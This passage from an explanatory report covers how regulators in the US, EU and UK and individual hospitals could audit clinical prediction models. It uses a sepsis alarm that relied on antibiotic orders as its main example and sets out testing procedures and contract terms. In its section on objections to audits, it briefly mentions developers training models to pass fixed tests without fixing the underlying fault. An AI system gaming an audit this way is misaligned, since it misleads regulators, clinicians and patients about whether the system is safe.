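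This rule covers tools that may fall outside device regulation, such as a readmission score, and it applies directly to companies like Epic. With the rule in place, hospitals would have known whether anyone had tested the sepsis model on outside patients, but they might not have known about the antibiotics. The inputs that a developer must disclose at a minimum are mostly personal and social characteristics, such as race, language and date of birth, and do not include drug orders.

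In December 2025 the health department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove these requirements as part of wider deregulation. The department argues that the disclosures burden developers and that hospitals make little use of them. A hospital's own data scientists could use the 31 items about a readmission score to decide what to test, even if few doctors will read them. Without the requirements, hospitals would have to negotiate for the information in their contracts, and small hospitals have little bargaining power.

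### The European Union's two sets of rules

European law requires more documentation. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. The manufacturer must submit a clinical evaluation. European guidance divides this evaluation into much the same three parts as the document the FDA withdrew, so the evaluation has the same gap.

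The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Medical AI counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body's approval, which covers most models that predict sepsis or death for clinicians. The manufacturer must examine the training data for biases, test the system's accuracy and robustness, and design it so that people can oversee it. The technical file must explain the system's general logic, what it optimises, and the relevance of its parameters.

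That last requirement concerns what a model has learned. The first Epic model was a logistic regression, so an assessor reading its file could have seen the weight on antibiotic orders, but would still have had to recognise it as a problem. The Act does not require manufacturers to measure performance before treatment begins. A foundation model with 120 million parameters has no short list of weights for an assessor to read.

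Notified bodies can also ask for more evidence, run their own tests, and examine the trained model itself if other reasonable ways of checking it have failed. Outside researchers usually lack these powers. An assessor with access to the model could remove features from the network or run thousands of edited patient records through it. Notified bodies have to keep what they learn confidential.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

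Manufacturers can combine the documents for both laws in one file, and the same notified body can assess them together. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of these duties do not apply directly. The Commission would instead add requirements through medical device law. This would spare companies some duplication, but whether they must explain what drives a model's output would depend on those later rules.

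### The British programme

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is still developing its rules for medical AI. The current regulations, which date from 2002, place much standalone software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The agency plans to move many of these products into higher classes, which require an outside assessor. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor devices already in use.

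In the MHRA's AI Airlock programme, companies and regulators work through problems with real products before the rules are settled. One problem in the first round was how to explain a model's output to clinicians. A national commission set up in September 2025 is advising the agency on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

Current regulations would probably not have exposed the sepsis model, especially if its maker could certify it without outside review. Monitoring might have caught missed cases, but only if hospitals traced them back to the alarm. The Airlock would be a sensible place to try audits, because a regulator can learn which tests are informative without first requiring them.

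### The case for requiring audits

The main reason to require audits is that a model can score well for the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia and X-ray models did. A regulator who sees only the usual accuracy figures will approve some models like these.

Auditing a model once also makes more sense than asking every buyer to do it. Epic's first sepsis alarm reached hundreds of hospitals, and few of them could have repeated the Michigan study. The company has the model, the training data and the people who built it, but may have little reason to look for faults that would delay its product. Outsiders often can't look for them even when they want to, as the researchers who audited skin-lesion classifiers found.

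Some fixes are easier to make before a product goes on sale. A developer can drop an input or change a label before training the model. Once hundreds of hospitals have set their thresholds and trained their staff to use it, replacing the model disrupts all of them.

### The case against

The methods for examining a network's internals are not yet reliable enough for regulators to use in deciding which products can be sold. Sparse autoencoders can produce different features each time someone trains them, and some shortcut detectors raise false alarms. Regulators who based rules on such methods would reject good models and approve bad ones, and the rules would be slow to change as the methods improved.

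There is also no agreed standard for passing an audit. Even a perfect audit only shows what a model relies on, and someone must decide whether that is acceptable. Relying on antibiotic orders is a serious fault in an alarm for undiagnosed sepsis, but it may be fine in a model that predicts how many intensive care beds a hospital will need tomorrow, because the orders indicate how ill its patients are. A blanket ban on using clinicians' decisions would make the bed-prediction model worse for no benefit.

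Audits cost money and take time, and delay can lead to deaths. If a sepsis alarm would prevent five deaths a month, a six-month delay would result in 30 more deaths. Audits are justified only if, across all the products they delay, they prevent more harm than the delays cause. Nobody knows how often audits would find faults serious enough to justify the wait. The expense would fall hardest on small companies and on hospitals that build their own models.

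Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets. A competitor with a model's weights could copy it, and a detailed description of the training data would help them build a similar one. Patient privacy is another reason for caution, since a model might have memorised parts of the records it was trained on.

Finally, a certificate can make people less careful. Doctors may stop questioning a model that has passed an audit, even though the audit tested only for the faults someone thought of. Developers may also train models to pass without correcting the underlying fault, as happened when Sainsbury and colleagues rewarded FlatASCEND for simulating the right drug effects. A fixed, public set of tests would encourage this.

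These objections are convincing against a rule that requires every company to explain its model's internal workings, but much weaker against simple behavioural tests. Deleting an order from a record gives the same result whoever does it, and the comparison that exposed the sepsis alarm needed only the times of orders and predictions, which hospitals already record. The disagreement about standards remains, but companies can report the results before anyone agrees on a pass mark.

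### Behavioural tests in the product file

A regulator could start by asking for a few tests suited to each product's purpose, along with the usual accuracy figures.

| Product | Test | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| sepsis alarm | stop the record at the first sign of treatment | AUROC and sensitivity, beside those of a simple baseline |
| mortality model | make one vital sign, then several, dangerous | how often predicted risk rises or falls |
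| X-ray classifier | swap markers and image edges between patients | how often the diagnosis changes |
| language model for triage | reword the case and change the answer format | how often the advice changes |

The company would explain any result that looks wrong. For example, if a model rated asthma patients low risk because of the care they receive, the product's instructions could warn hospitals not to use the score to withhold that care. The file would give the regulator a specific reason to restrict the product's use, which an AUROC would not.

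The regulator could publish the kinds of test it uses but keep some of the patient records secret, to stop companies from training models just to pass the tests. It would also have to review the tests regularly.

Tests like these could fit into existing procedures. The FDA could add them to the draft guidance it plans to finish, or to the benchmarking stage described in its discussion paper. European notified bodies could ask for them when they assess a manufacturer's technical file. The company would not have to disclose its model's weights in either case.

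### Access for independent assessors

An outside assessor is useful because a company chooses which results to show. For behavioural tests, the assessor needs only the model's predictions, as long as the company can't tell which submitted records are tests. Sparse autoencoders and ablation also require access to the model's activations, and the assessor could do this work on the company's computers under a confidentiality agreement.

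Many future products will be built on another company's foundation model, so the manufacturer may not know much about the training data. The FDA's discussion paper suggests a voluntary master file for such models. A master file lets a supplier give confidential information directly to the agency, which can use it to review a customer's product without showing it to the customer. This would protect trade secrets, but a supplier with something to hide could decline to file.

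The FDA has also asked what role independent evaluators should play, according to Digital Health Insights. If a company chooses and pays its own assessor, the assessor has a reason to be lenient. That incentive would be weaker if companies paid a fee to the regulator, which then appointed the assessor. Publishing a short summary of each assessment would let hospitals compare products.

### Conditional approval

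Some questions can only be answered in hospitals. A regulator could therefore let a company sell a model for a limited time, or to a limited number of hospitals, while the company collects more evidence. The FDA is considering something similar for generative AI. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), it would accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for declining performance.

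Conditional approval would get useful products to patients sooner, but it would expose some patients to faults that earlier testing could have found. It would be hard to justify for a sepsis alarm if the developer had never checked how well the alarm detects sepsis before the first antibiotic order, because that check needs only old records. It makes more sense for questions that remain after such tests, like whether doctors respond to the alarm.

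A condition of approval also has to be enforceable. Hospitals that have built their procedures around a model will resist losing it, and a regulator may hesitate to withdraw a product that seems to work. Regulators can put the burden on the company by having the approval expire on a fixed date unless it submits the promised evidence.

The evidence required for renewal matters as much as the deadline. A regulator who renewed approvals based on accuracy alone could renew a model whose predictions are harmful but self-fulfilling. Requiring the kind of randomised trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend would be safer.

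## What a hospital could do before switching a model on

Hospitals can run such tests before regulators require them. In a *Health Affairs* survey summarised by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, about 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked their models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked them for bias.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models built into their record software in 2024. The table shows how many of those hospitals tested them.

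| Check | Year | All or most models | Some or few models |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 2023 | 63% | 17% |
| accuracy | 2024 | 71% | 11% |
| bias | 2023 | 44% | 29% |
| bias | 2024 | 57% | 17% |
| performance after launch | 2024 | 58% | 20% |

The 44% in the *Health Affairs* survey therefore probably refers to hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias, and more hospitals had checked at least one. Testing also became more thorough within a year. But hospitals reported this themselves, and about half of those surveyed did not reply. Of the hospitals using models in 2024, 21% did not know whether anyone had checked for bias. A hospital could also truthfully say it had checked accuracy if it had computed a single AUROC.

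The newest figures come from Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. In 2025, 69% of hospitals used predictive models of any kind, and 57% used models built into their record software, compared with 71% the year before. Use may have fallen, but the 2024 and 2025 figures are not strictly comparable because the 2024 figure leaves out hospitals that answered "don't know" and the 2025 figure counts them as non-users.

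Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger group. MedTech Dive reported that about 79% of hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from the company that supplies their record software. The hospitals that rely most on a vendor's testing are therefore often the least able to check it.

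### Guidance and certification

In 2025 the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes companies, issued guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to put someone with technical expertise in charge and to keep checking each tool after launch, with the most frequent checks for tools that influence clinical decisions. Before buying, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested the tool, how it looked for bias, and whether it will validate the tool on patients like the hospital's own.

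These questions are sensible, but they don't cover what a model relies on. Epic could have answered all three about its first sepsis model without mentioning antibiotic orders.

The guidance is not a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need in order to bill insurers. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) expect it to matter in court, because judges may use it to decide what reasonable care requires. A doctor sued over a model's mistake could argue that checking the model was the hospital's job.

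In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary AI certificate for hospitals. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, announced in July that it was the first health network to earn the certificate (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). The group says the certificate signals that it has safeguards, monitoring and staff education. The certificate does not validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certified hospital could therefore still be using an alarm that bases its warnings on its doctors' orders.

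### How Mayo Clinic introduces radiology software

Mayo Clinic's radiology department has put 17 algorithms of its own into use, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the department introduces them. Staff start with a limited rollout, checking that the right images reach the algorithm and that results arrive quickly enough. Volunteer radiologists then try it in their daily work to see whether it performs as expected and meets a clinical need. The team also lists possible hazards and how to reduce them. If the results are good, the department makes the algorithm generally available, usually at one site first.

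A committee requires a yearly review of every algorithm. The review covers failures, changes in scanners and patients, and whether radiologists still find the algorithm useful.

Most of these algorithms outline organs or improve images, so a radiologist can often see when one has gone wrong. A ward doctor can't tell from a risk model's output that a predicted risk of 8% should have been 30%. A hospital that used Mayo's process for a risk model would therefore need further tests to find such errors.

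### Auditing an accurate fracture detector

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to look for such errors. The auditor first defines the clinical task, then identifies what could go wrong, which part of the system could cause it, and what would happen to the patient. For instance, a hip-fracture detector might miss a fracture because a metal implant hides part of the bone. A radiologist who reads every X-ray may catch the error, but if she reads them in an order set by the detector, the patient may wait for hours.

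The auditor uses this map to decide what to test. In exploratory error analysis, clinicians look for common features among the model's mistakes. Subgroup testing compares error rates between types of patient, disease or equipment. In adversarial testing, the auditor tries to make the model fail, for example by rotating or cropping an X-ray.

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited a hip-fracture detector trained on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They first compared it with five radiologists on 200 X-rays with fractures and 200 without. The detector's AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. It was still 0.980 on patients from Stanford in California, so by the usual standards the detector was ready for use.

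Further testing revealed two problems. One was that the threshold chosen in Adelaide no longer gave the same balance between missed fractures and false alarms at Stanford. The AUROC didn't reveal this because it depends only on how the scores rank the cases. If another hospital's scanner lowered every score by 0.2, for example, the ranking would stay the same but some fractures would no longer trigger an alert.

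The detector also made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, which thickens and deforms bone. Comparing results by age and sex would probably not have revealed this, and such patients are too few to affect the AUROC much.

A hospital can address both problems by using its own X-rays to set the threshold and telling radiologists to ignore the detector when the bones look abnormal. Liu, Glocker and colleagues want developers and hospitals to share responsibility for audits. That makes sense here because the developer can retrain the detector, but only the hospital can set a local threshold.

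### An illustrative procedure for a ward alarm

The procedure below and the model it tests are invented for illustration. The model scores every ward patient each hour for the risk of death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours. A high score triggers a call to a rapid response nurse. Before seeing any test results, the hospital writes down which ones would stop deployment, so that nobody can relax the standard afterwards.

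| Step | Access needed | Staff needed | Result that stops deployment | Result that limits use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. test before clinicians react | past records with times, and the model's hourly scores | data analyst, ward doctor | ranks patients no better than a simple score from vital signs | warns only minutes before staff act |
| 2. invent critical patients | a copy of the model that accepts edited records | data analyst, two intensivists | risk falls when several vital signs become dangerous | does not react to one danger, such as low temperature |
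| 3. remove inputs | same as step 2 | data analyst, ward nurse, pharmacist | most correct alarms disappear without staff's orders | alarms depend on a test that some wards rarely order |
| 4. test the internals | weights and activations | machine learning specialist | predictions in many patients depend on a cue with no medical basis, and edited records confirm it | the same, but on one ward only |
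| 5. run a silent trial | live connection to the hospital's records | IT staff, data analyst, doctors and nurses | most alarms come after staff have already called for help | more alarms at night than the team can answer |

For step 1, the ward doctor decides which entries show that staff were already worried, such as a call to the rapid response team or an urgent blood gas test. The analyst then compares each patient who deteriorated with several who did not, and who had been on the ward equally long, using the same number of hours of scores for everyone. This avoids the problem in the Michigan sepsis study, where patients without sepsis probably had more hours in which to reach a high score.

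A model that warns only ten minutes early may still speed up a response. The hospital could use it as a backup, but should not let nurses treat a low score as a reason to check a patient less often.

In step 2, the analyst changes the vital signs of several hundred real, stable patients. Without seeing the model's scores, the intensivists discard impossible cases and mark those that someone should see within the hour. Marking urgency means they don't have to guess who would die, which made many of the labels for Pias and colleagues' invented patients doubtful. If the model misses very low temperatures, the hospital can add a simple temperature alarm and still use the model for everything else.

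Step 3 needs a comparison, because any deletion makes a record look unusual. Suppose the model raises 50 correct alarms on past records. Only 15 remain after the analyst deletes antibiotic, blood culture and lactate orders, but 47 remain after the analyst deletes the same number of unrelated orders, such as laxatives. In that case, most of the alarms depend on orders that staff place when they are worried, and the hospital should not use the model to find patients whom staff have missed. The analyst should delete related orders together, since a blood culture order can reveal the same suspicion as an antibiotic order.

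Few hospitals could do step 4 on their own, and skipping it should not block a model that passes the other steps. It is mainly useful for suggesting more edited records for step 3. The methods can miss what a model relies on, so finding nothing suspicious would not make up for a bad result in another step.

### What a silent trial adds

A silent trial can expose faults that tests on past records miss. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 9:30. If the hospital's database files the result under 8:00, a test on old records gives it to the model 90 minutes too early. On live data the model doesn't get the result until 9:30, so its alarms come later. The same happens when nurses write down vital signs during a round and enter them at the end.

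The trial also shows how much work the alarm would create. If the alarm goes off 12 times a day among 200 ward patients and a nurse takes 30 minutes to respond each time, the hospital needs six hours of nursing time a day. Managers can then raise the threshold or hire staff before anyone depends on the alarm.

A silent trial raises an ethical problem because the model may correctly flag a patient whom the staff have missed. A researcher who sees the alarm in time can hardly ignore it, but warning the ward changes the outcome that the trial is measuring. One solution is for researchers to review alarms only the next day. This delay is easier to defend while nobody knows whether the alarms are useful, and the hospital should end the trial once it has enough evidence to decide.

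### Too few deteriorating patients

Richwine and colleagues' figures suggest that about half of American acute care hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Suppose one of them treats 4,000 ward patients a year, 40 of whom deteriorate, and the model flags 24 of the 40. Its sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% margin of error for a share $p$ measured on $n$ patients is roughly

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

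With 40 patients, the true sensitivity could be between about 45% and 75%. With 400, it would be between 55% and 65%, but the hospital would need ten years to collect them, and by then its patients and treatments would have changed. Checking for bias is even harder, because a minority group might include only five of the 40.

Ten similar hospitals could pool their results and have 400 cases within a year. But the average could hide a failure at one of them, like the prediction of intensive care admission that worked in Boston and failed in Chicago. So each hospital should also look at its own results, even if only a large difference would stand out.

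Steps 2 and 3 avoid much of this problem because they compare a model's scores for the same patient before and after an edit to the record. They don't require data on deaths, so a small hospital with an analyst and a copy of the model can run them on thousands of ordinary records in an afternoon. They show what changes the score, but not how many deteriorating patients the alarm will catch.

### What to put in the contract

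A hospital has the most influence over a vendor before it signs a contract. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend a right to audit how vendors use patient data, but not what their models have learned. Black Book Market Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* advises hospitals to demand audit rights and material explaining the model in every vendor agreement. This is a press release from a market research company, but the advice is reasonable.

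The illustrative procedure would require a contract giving the hospital a test copy of the model that accepts edited records and returns every score with its time. The vendor could keep the weights and run step 4 on its own computers while the hospital's specialist watches. The contract should also require notice before each update, since an update can invalidate the test results. It should let the hospital share its findings with others, because otherwise each hospital might have to discover the same fault for itself.

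Documentation alone is a poor substitute. According to Stanford's *Flying in the Dark*, a review of Epic's models found that 90% of them largely followed the dozen most common reporting recommendations, but that the models met barely 40% of all 220 recommendations in 15 guidelines.

Researchers, like vendors, can withhold what outsiders need to run or rebuild a model. Liu, Arena and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction*, reviewed 101 published models of cardiovascular risk and found that 91 came without code, a calculator or any equivalent. Models with high AUROCs were no better documented or tested than the others.

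A small hospital can't easily threaten to leave its record software vendor, but it could join a purchasing group that insists on the same terms for all its members. If the vendor still refuses, the hospital can run steps 1 and 5 using only the scores that appear in its own system, and ask the vendor to run steps 2 and 3 on records the hospital has edited.

### Sharing the work between hospitals

Palmieri and colleagues doubt that thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same evaluation. They point out that hospitals don't test every doctor's competence from scratch, because state licensing agencies have already done much of that work. No such agency exists for AI, but CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories that would assess models for hospitals.

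The Biden administration supported this approach, but the Trump administration opposes it. The objection is that a coalition with many industry members could favour the largest vendors and effectively become a regulator. A laboratory paid by vendors would also have an incentive to be lenient, and a university hospital that runs a laboratory may sell its own models, so it would be assessing its competitors.

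Many hospitals now rely on tests by the company selling the model, which is a worse conflict of interest than the laboratories have. Hospitals could reduce the laboratories' conflicts by paying for assessments jointly and requiring the laboratories to publish every result, including failures. Oala and colleagues suggest that an independent body, perhaps appointed by a government, could carry out audits and produce standard reports. They also want trial audits, in which assessors test a draft procedure on real products before anyone relies on it.

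A shared laboratory could run steps 2 to 4 once for all hospitals that use the same version of a model with the same settings, because editing a record changes the model's output in the same way wherever the test takes place. Each hospital has to run steps 1 and 5 itself, because they depend on how soon its staff notice a sick patient, when results reach its records and how many nurses can answer an alarm.

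### After the alarm goes live

Some failures happen only after a model has passed every test. Cook and colleagues report that weekly runs of a Mayo Clinic algorithm that maps nerve pathways in the brain suddenly fell to zero. The descriptions attached to the MRI images had changed, so the system no longer sent the images to the algorithm. A weekly count of runs revealed the fault, which tests before launch could not have found because the descriptions had not yet changed.

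A ward alarm could fail unnoticed if a laboratory renamed a blood test, because staff might take the lack of alarms to mean that their patients were well. The hospital should therefore count alarms and missing inputs every day, which takes little work and doesn't require waiting to see which patients deteriorate.

Monitoring can't show whether the alarm saves lives, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. To find out, the hospital would need to run a randomised trial, with the alarm live on some wards and silent on the others.

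| Patients | Deaths without alarms | Deaths with alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged by the model | 20 | 15 |
| 900 not flagged | 18 | 24 |
| all 1,000 | 38 | 39 |

Flagged patients do better because nurses reach them sooner. But the nurses then have less time for unflagged patients, and the extra deaths in that group cancel out the benefit. A hospital that tracked only flagged patients would miss those deaths and conclude that the alarm worked.

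A trial with 1,000 patients per group would be far too small to distinguish these differences from chance. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in deaths from 3% to 2.5% takes about 17,000 patients per group, and more if the trial randomizes whole wards instead of individual patients. A small hospital can't run such a trial alone, but it could join one with other hospitals.
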